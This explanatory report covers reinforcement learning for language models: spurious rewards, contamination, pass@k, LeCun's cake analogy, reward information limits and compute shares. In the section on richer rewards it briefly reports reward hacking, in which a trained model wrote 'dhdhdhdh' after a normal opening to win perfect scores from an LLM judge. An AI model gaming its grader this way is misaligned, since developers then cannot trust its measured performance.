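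A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, the limit GRPO places on how much one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should have no consistent effect, since they raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise far enough to reach it, so clipping restricts only decreases. For a rare token, clipping restricts both increases and decreases. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

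*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations, one of which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which was newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the explanation further, hypothesising that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

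The other explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family. Its supporters report gains on models other than Qwen and calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies differed in their prompts, models and clipping.

The starting score may also be unreliable. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the scores in several papers, including this one, differed from those in official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. In Karan and Du's experiment, lowering the temperature alone raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19 points. A test this sensitive to sampling and answer format is a poor measure of whether a model has learned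 to reason.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts billions of weights, but it can work with far fewer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 numbers, which controlled small changes throughout the network along directions already important in its weight matrices. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

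Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters of text. That is too little to hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues explain the difference from imitation by what the model has to learn under each method. Imitation trains it on every word of a solution, relevant or not, whereas rewards separate the features that matter from those that vary by chance.

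GSM8K is easy for current models, and Alibaba had already tuned this model to follow instructions. In a second experiment, training 13 numbers on harder problems raised its GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. Its average across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lacked the instruction tuning, training 196 numbers produced only 29% of the gain from training every weight. Qwen also needed fewer trained numbers than Llama, which may again mean that it had seen similar problems in pretraining. Training a few numbers therefore produces much of the improvement on familiar problems, but harder tests and less prepared models need larger changes.

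### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues that base models catch up mainly in domains where pretraining had already trained them well. Its recipe trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Like earlier recipes, it penalises drift from a reference model, but it periodically replaces the reference with a newer copy of the model being trained, so the model can keep moving away from where it began. The training tasks include logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code.

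*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models on about 3,400 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Over all the questions, ProRL's second model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

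Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which supports the argument that reinforcement learning adds more where pretraining was thinner. A small OLMo model with more room to improve also had more gains and losses in mathematics, gaining 83 questions and losing 104. Some gains and losses must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will still fail 8,192 times in a row in 37% of tests. But chance would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it does not explain why ProRL had nearly four times as many losses as gains.

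The mathematics results at these budgets are less informative. Within 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and ProRL's first model solved 83.3%, but random guessing would solve almost all of them. Wu and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with imitation, using the same starting model and data. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt and imitation 36.0%, but with 256 attempts imitation led by 66.9% to 55.2%. So the loss of coverage was not an inevitable result of specialising in mathematics.

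### Combining known skills

Tests on web-trained models have a basic weakness, because nobody knows everything the models have read. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this with an artificial task. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings. A function might, for example, reverse a string or repeat its first letter. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another.

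The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also found that the pass@k gap closes only on tasks where the base model already does well, and suggest that earlier negative results came from testing on such tasks.

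Other experiments had broadly similar results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the number puzzle Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned balanced arrangements first and still had trouble with some long, lopsided ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

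*OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical generalisation, reports strong gains on isolated skills that did not reliably carry over to problems combining them. Training brought no improvement on problems that needed both greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. The poor transfer from isolated skills fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that models learn to combine skills only by practising combinations. *OMEGA* also found that joint training can help when the skills are closely related. The string experiments did not test whether models can discover a new strategy, which is harder than combining known steps.

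### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

In the most complete controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue of Carnegie Mellon University generated their own word problems, so they knew everything in the model's training data. Each problem has a chosen number of arithmetic steps and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 steps, then trained it with GRPO on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every reasoning step and the final number were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

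On problems of 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and also on problems of 15 to 20 steps, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not work as well.

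Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two sides tested different conditions. Researchers who found no new ability had mostly used mathematics and code that pretraining already covered, while those who found new ability had mostly used tasks with little coverage. Reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but sometimes solvable. As the model improves, problems that were too hard can become suitable for the next round of training.

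Greater reliability on individual steps can give a model a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It then solves a 10-step problem in 0.6% of attempts and a 20-step problem in 0.004%. Given 128 attempts, it has a 54% chance of solving the 10-step problem at least once and a 0.5% chance of solving the 20-step problem. If practice on 10-step problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves 20-step problems 36% of the time with a single attempt. Training has only made correct steps that the model could already produce more likely, but the model can now solve whole problems that it almost never solved before.

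The prior still matters in this account. Another experiment varied how many two-step problems in a second setting the model saw during pretraining. When these problems made up none or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning could not get the model to apply its skills in that setting. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there. The threshold may not be 1% elsewhere, because this model had only a hundred million parameters and was trained only on such problems, which makes it far simpler than a commercial one.

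Some results from ordinary language models are consistent with reinforcement learning adding abilities. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from early pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, where these weak models had plenty of room to improve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near a model's limit, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, although the teacher supplied some of the new ability.

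*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction in general terms, arguing that reinforcement learning can help to create abilities when developers combine rewards with search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can reach. Agents that search documents or use tools meet this condition because their environment gives them new information. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent solved more in two attempts after training than its base model did in sixteen. That is a large gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the ability is new, since base models in mathematics often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

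### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for years. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing on the third day of a run. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

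No training text contained these proofs, so the systems were not repeating known solutions. But a model can produce a new proof by combining steps it learned in pretraining, and a long search with a proof checker can find a combination that the model would rarely write in one attempt. Measuring what reinforcement learning contributed would require giving the base model the same tools, time and number of attempts.

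## What did LeCun's cake comparison claim, and does its count of information hold?

On standard mathematics tests, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it already learned in pretraining. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, described similar roles for the two kinds of learning in 2016, before large language models existed. He told the NIPS machine learning conference that if intelligence is a cake, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He supported the comparison by counting how many bits of information a learner receives from each example. The count is about right for pass-or-fail rewards, but it does not measure how useful the bits are.

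### The 2016 slide

Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, while supervised learning uses examples that come with the right answers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. LeCun's slides *A Path to AI*, from about the same time, give these figures for each kind of learning.

| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information received |
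|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Reinforcement | A single number, given once in a while | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Sponge | Unsupervised | Any part of the input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits per sample |

LeCun argued that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can usefully be. He quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so a person would need about 100,000 constraints per second to set every synapse. Only the senses supply constraints at that rate, which is far higher than the rate from rewards or labels.

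The figure of millions of bits is roughly the size of the raw data. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes about 1.6 million bits. Much of a video frame repeats the previous one, and much of the rest is impossible to predict, so the frame contains far less useful information than that. LeCun warned on his slide that "these are unreliable bits!"

On another slide, LeCun wrote that the comparison was "not a jab at RL" and noted that Facebook's researchers had just used reinforcement learning to win a competition in the video game Doom. But he added that learning from rewards without a model of the world worked in games but not really in the real world.

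The cake comparison suggests that reinforcement learning receives little information, uses little computing power and contributes little to the result. LeCun's figures concern only the amount of information. A learner could need a lot of computing power to obtain very few bits, and those bits could still determine whether the model is useful.

### Later versions and a reply with more cherries

Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that LeCun renamed the sponge that year, from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. A program hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. Next-token prediction works this way, since the hidden part is always the next piece of text. LeCun expected the next advances to come from self-supervised learning with huge amounts of data and very large networks, which is a fair description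 of what followed.

Researchers at DeepMind had answered the original slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at the same conference in 2017, along with a method called hindsight experience replay. If a robot arm tries to push a block to a target and misses, the method relabels the attempt as a success at pushing the block to where it stopped, so the robot learns from every failure how to reach some location.

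Relabelling can greatly increase the information the robot gets from an attempt. If the block was equally likely to stop in any of 1,000 places, its final position carries about 10 bits. If the robot completes the task once in a thousand tries, a reward for a failed attempt carries about 0.0014 bits. But relabelling only suits tasks in which the actual outcome could have been the goal. It is seldom useful for mathematics problems, because a wrong answer to one is seldom the right answer to another worth solving.

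LeCun used the cake again at Davos in January 2026. According to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he still compared reinforcement learning to the cherry and called it "so inefficient" that a car learning to drive this way would have to go off a cliff thousands of times. By then his main disagreement with other developers was about the sponge, which stands for self-supervised learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly with language. He had spent years trying to predict video, which proved much harder because a model can list the probability of every possible next word but not of every possible next frame.

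In *World Models*, a talk in Zürich in June, LeCun (2026) said that larger language models with "a few tricks" in reinforcement learning would not reach human-like intelligence. He calculated that a large model's training text amounts to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. To the objection that video is repetitive, he replied that a learner needs repetition to find any pattern. That is true, but repetition also makes a count of raw bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

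### How much a pass-or-fail reward can tell a learner

Information theory provides a more careful count. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log2 p bits, so a surprising event provides more than an expected one. If a model succeeds with probability p, a success provides −log2 p bits and a failure −log2(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one reward:

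H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this comes to 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.001, a success provides almost 10 bits but is so rare that it adds only 0.010 to the average. Failures add 0.0014, for a total of about 0.011 bits per attempt.

In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares this limit with supervised learning. If a question has a single correct answer, seeing that answer provides −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the model had assigned to it.

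| Chance of success | Bits per reward | Attempts needed for one bit | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 47,000 | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 12 | 0.01 |

A model that rarely succeeds learns a great deal from seeing the correct answer and almost nothing from a reward that grades its own answer. Above a 50% success rate, the reward carries more information than the correct answer does. Patel assumes that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. If so, a model trained from scratch spends most of its training at success rates where it learns very little from rewards.

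Starting from a better model therefore raises both the chance of earning a reward and the information each attempt can provide. If pretraining lifts the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, each attempt can provide 25 times as much information with the same checker and questions. A random network with a 10^-94 chance of writing the right answer would get about 3 × 10^-92 bits from each attempt. Developers who keep questions that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time get at least 0.72 bits per attempt.

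The limit applies to each question separately, so questions that a model always or never solves provide nothing, whatever its average score.

### Comparing rewards with pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 well into pretraining, because the preceding text makes most tokens easy to predict.

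A reasoning model that receives one pass-or-fail reward per attempt gets at most 1 bit of information from each attempt. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum length for the attempts of early reasoning models, and guessed a million for software tasks that take people more than an hour. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide 30,000 times as much information per token as a 10,000-token attempt, and 3 million times as much as a million-token attempt.

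For example, the 5.3 million answers used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero could have provided at most one bit each, or about 670 kilobytes in total. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even at 1 bit per token, a lower estimate than Ord's, that is nearly 2 terabytes, about 2.8 million times as much.

These proportions are close to the ones on LeCun's slide, but text does not provide millions of bits per sample. A 4,000-token passage at 1 to 3 bits per token contains 4,000 to 12,000 bits, which is near the top of the range he gave for supervised learning. Next-token prediction also resembles supervised learning because each prediction is a choice from a fixed list with one right answer. Pretraining gets so much information because it uses billions of such passages, and nobody has to label them.

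### A test with a small adapter

If rewards provide so little information, a model should not need many adjustable weights to store it. John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines tested this prediction in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + γBA

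Here γ is a constant, and B and A are matrices with far fewer entries than W. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, then needs only about 3 million trainable numbers.

In one experiment the model practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems, giving 32 answers to each. At 1 bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, well within the capacity of even the smallest adapter. That adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. When the team instead trained models to imitate large sets of worked answers, small adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

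The count of information predicts that contrast, but the contrast does not prove that the count is right. A small correction would also be enough if the pretrained model needed little change, however much information the rewards contained. The experiment in which training 13 numbers produced much of the gain on familiar problems suggests that the model often does need little change.

Schulman also gives a mathematical argument for the limit. In the simplest version of this kind of training, each update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction shows how to change the weights to make an answer more likely, and a program can calculate it without knowing whether the answer was right. Anything the update reveals about the reward function must therefore come from the advantage. For a given training history,

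I(G; R) ≤ H(A) ≤ log2 B

where I(G; R) is the information that the update G provides about the reward function R, H(A) is the information in the advantage, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. The size of the model does not appear in the formula.

Karpathy made the same complaint to Patel, saying that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute and get one number as its reward, which training then applies to every token it wrote. If the model tried two wrong approaches before finding the right one, training reinforces all three.

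So the reward carries little information and doesn't show which steps earned it. Comparing many attempts can partly help identify those steps, since wrong steps should be more common in failed attempts, but it takes more experience. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning improves on imitation, because it can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

### What a bit is worth

In the earlier example of a task whose only correct answer is 20 tokens long, picking that answer out of all possible strings takes 312 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 needs only about 10 more bits. Pretraining has then supplied 97% of the information and left 3% for rewards, much like a cake and its cherry. But a small share of the information can make most of the practical difference. Here, the last 10 bits raise the model's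 success rate from about one in 1,250 attempts to 100%.

Bits from pretraining also vary in value. Ord acknowledges that much of the information in internet text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment, whereas information about success or failure nearly always matters to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, an essay from July 2026, makes this its main argument and describes pretraining as a flood of information about the wrong objective. Predicting every token teaches a model to succeed at a task only incidentally, while a reward concerns only that success.

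The essay points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, while training a model repeatedly on its own successful answers works less well, even though every token then provides a signal. If only the number of bits mattered, the second method should win easily. The essay calls its explanation speculative and offers no measurements. However, the 13-number experiment had a similar result, with rewards raising the model's score more than worked solutions did.

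Pretraining is still necessary. Even according to the essay, rewards provide too few bits for a model to learn a language from scratch, and reinforcement learning works when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs. Mid-training also reduces how much the model has to learn from rewards.

Rewards also provide information that existing text cannot, because they concern the model's own attempts. A textbook may explain how to solve an equation, but it doesn't address a particular model's tendency to drop a minus sign halfway through. Patel makes a similar point in the Dwarkesh Podcast post, where he says that training text may contain instructions for a task without the reasoning that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

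Ord suggests that the shortage of information limits the range of what a model learns more than how well it learns. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, while rewards train a model only on the tasks that developers choose. He expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training.

Some evidence goes against the strongest form of this idea. Kimi K2.7 Code improved on tests unlike its training tasks, and training on a single mathematics problem improved another model's performance in physics and chemistry. But these skills are closely related to the ones trained, and Ord's prediction concerns abilities much further from the training tasks.

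### Raising the number of bits

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but developers can use richer rewards. A score that counts how many of 15 tests a program passed has 16 possible values, so it can carry up to 4 bits. Ord doubts that partial scores can provide more than a few useful bits, however fine the grading.

Developers could also grade every step of an attempt. Karpathy told Patel that this is hard to automate because it isn't obvious how much credit a partial solution deserves. Developers often use another language model as the judge, but the model being trained eventually learns to exploit the judge's errors. In one case, the rewards suddenly became nearly perfect because the model had learned to begin a solution normally and then write "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as completely correct.

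On-policy distillation provides a detailed signal without asking for a verdict. A small model, the student, writes its own answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for a token x is

log π_teacher(x) − log π_student(x)

with both probabilities depending on the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the reward is log(0.05), or about −3. If they agree, it is zero. An answer of 6,000 tokens thus receives 6,000 grades instead of one.

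Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model solved it as an arithmetic problem, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model heavily penalised the tokens that began this reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens. An ordinary reward would have penalised every token in the response.

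On-policy distillation can take much less compute than learning from rewards alone. The same article cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps.

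These figures don't include training the teacher, which must already be good at the task. The student must also be able to produce a reasonable range of useful attempts, because the teacher can grade only what the student writes. When a task depends on facts the student has never seen, such as those in a company's internal documents, the researchers first train it on text containing those facts. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) combines the teacher's grades with rewards for the final result.

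AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, also learned from more than wins and losses. Its network learned to copy the results of its own search, which considered many possible continuations before each move. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast post estimates that such training provides hundreds of bits per game. Self-play helped too, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where the final result is most informative.

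A language model acting as an agent receives error messages, web pages and the results of its commands, which together contain far more information than its reward. Standard training uses them only as context for the next action. Thinking Machines suggests that a model also trained to predict them might learn much more from each attempt. This would be self-supervised learning from the agent's own experience. The resulting agent would resemble the one in LeCun's 2016 slides, which predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one.

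## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning now?

In 2022, reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing power, or compute, as pretraining. By 2026, at least one developer, Cursor, had used more compute after pretraining than had gone into pretraining its base model. The largest laboratories do not publish the split for their newest models, so outsiders cannot say what share is normal today.

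### From 2% to parity

OpenAI published compute figures for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 calculations per second. Training the model to imitate good answers took another 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure.

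DeepSeek has published enough data to track its training compute over a year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model a month later, took 147,000 GPU hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining figure. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 of those hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating worked examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000.

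*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) argued that developers of open models were putting too little compute into post-training, the training that follows pretraining. DeepSeek's own post-training compute had passed 10% of the amount used for pretraining, which means at least 266,000 GPU hours if the comparison is with V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek used this compute to train separate specialist models in six areas, such as mathematics and web search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers, followed by thousands more steps of reinforcement learning.

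OpenAI has disclosed how much its reinforcement learning compute grew, but not what share of training compute it makes up. OpenAI (2025) wrote when it introduced its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 that it had pushed reinforcement learning "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute and still saw clear gains. If reinforcement learning for the predecessor, o1, had used 1% as much compute as o1's pretraining, the figure for o3 would be about 10% of that pretraining compute, or about half if o1 had used 5%.

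The first claim that reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as pretraining came in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that the two stages used equal compute, a more exact claim than any in xAI's written announcement.

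Other accounts of the launch are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tenfold increase was over Grok 3, but xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, quoted by R&D World, claimed ten times as much as any rival model. Elon Musk added that training as a whole had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If that is right, and pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal compute, then pretraining also grew at least fivefold.

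Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's entire training took 246 million GPU hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, that was more than 800 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further for its Composer 1.5 model than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning for Composer 1 must have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

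A much higher figure, about 85% of total compute, has been reported for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. Even if it is correct, it covers all of Cursor's own training, which included further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* attributes the figure to Cursor's launch graphic, but Digital Applied (2026) attributes it to an estimate by the training company DataCamp. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* doesn't break down the compute.

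The newest disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic are about pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so the records cannot show how either company divides its compute between the two stages.

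| Date | Model | What the figure covers | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | Reinforcement learning | 1.6% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Zero, worked examples and R1 | 5.5% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Reinforcement learning, ten times the earlier amount | Undisclosed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning | Roughly equal, by xAI's loose description |
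| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Further pretraining and reinforcement learning | Over 500%, if the unconfirmed 85% is right |
| November–December 2026 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest | Pretraining loss only | Undisclosed |

The share has clearly risen, but the table does not show a steady climb across the industry. DeepSeek was at a little over 10% five months after xAI announced near parity.

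### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The share depends heavily on the unit. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used an estimated 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of its base model's pretraining text. Pretraining takes about six calculations per weight for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about ten, with two to generate the token, six to learn from it, and two to compare the model with the reference model for the drift penalty. By that count, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 0.4% as much arithmetic as pretraining, but it took 3.8% as many GPU hours.

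Each token of R1-Zero's training took about 17 times as much GPU time as a token of pretraining, but less than twice as much arithmetic. This estimate depends on the length of the answers, and the GPU-time ratio would fall to about 2.7 if every answer had reached the maximum length.

Generating the attempts takes much of the extra time. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. During generation, the model must finish one token before starting the next, and the chip must reread the weights from memory for each one, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which prices each stage of training for a small model, assumes that pretraining uses 40% of a chip's capacity and that generation uses less.

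Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used 5 to 14 times as much compute to write answers as to learn from them, so about 7% to 17% of the compute went into changing the weights. Lambert adds that the GPUs assigned to learning sat idle about 75% of the time. A company's compute figure will include that idle time if it counts GPU hours rather than calculations.

Training agents adds another kind of waiting, because the program that checks their work may have to install software and run a long series of tests. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took so long. Cursor reports attempts hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

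Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on how much compute went into pretraining. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. A company that adapts someone else's model can reach a high percentage with less compute than a frontier laboratory uses, by choosing a base that took little compute to train. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The compute it uses for reinforcement learning could grow considerably and still be a smaller share of the total.

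Most published figures also leave out experiments. DeepSeek's 147,000 hours, for example, do not include its first tests of the method, which used a model with 30 billion parameters and different chips.

### What additional compute buys

OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for o3 followed the same pattern of "more compute = better performance" as pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to measure that pattern, and found that it flattens. Their curve for the success rate R after an amount of compute C is

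R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU hours and B equal to 1, reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU hours. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 59.6%. With compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, the middle of this curve looks almost straight. A developer who has measured only that part could reasonably report a steady trend, so the finding does not contradict OpenAI's.

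Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU hours of one run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the extrapolated curve matched the results up to 100,000 hours. Many choices of algorithm changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling but barely changed the ceiling. Some did change it, including more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer and a longer limit on answers. A larger starting model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model's performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

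*DeepSearch* (2025) describes similar diminishing returns for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where extra training steps brought only marginal gains as compute grew exponentially. Searching systematically through branching solutions during training improved the model faster than more steps of DAPO did.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) is more pessimistic. It compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, which plot the model's AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for reinforcement learning and the other for thinking at inference. Ord read the training line as half as steep as the thinking line. Going from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much thinking, so it would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that a gain as large as the step between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than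 the last, would require roughly a million times more reinforcement learning.
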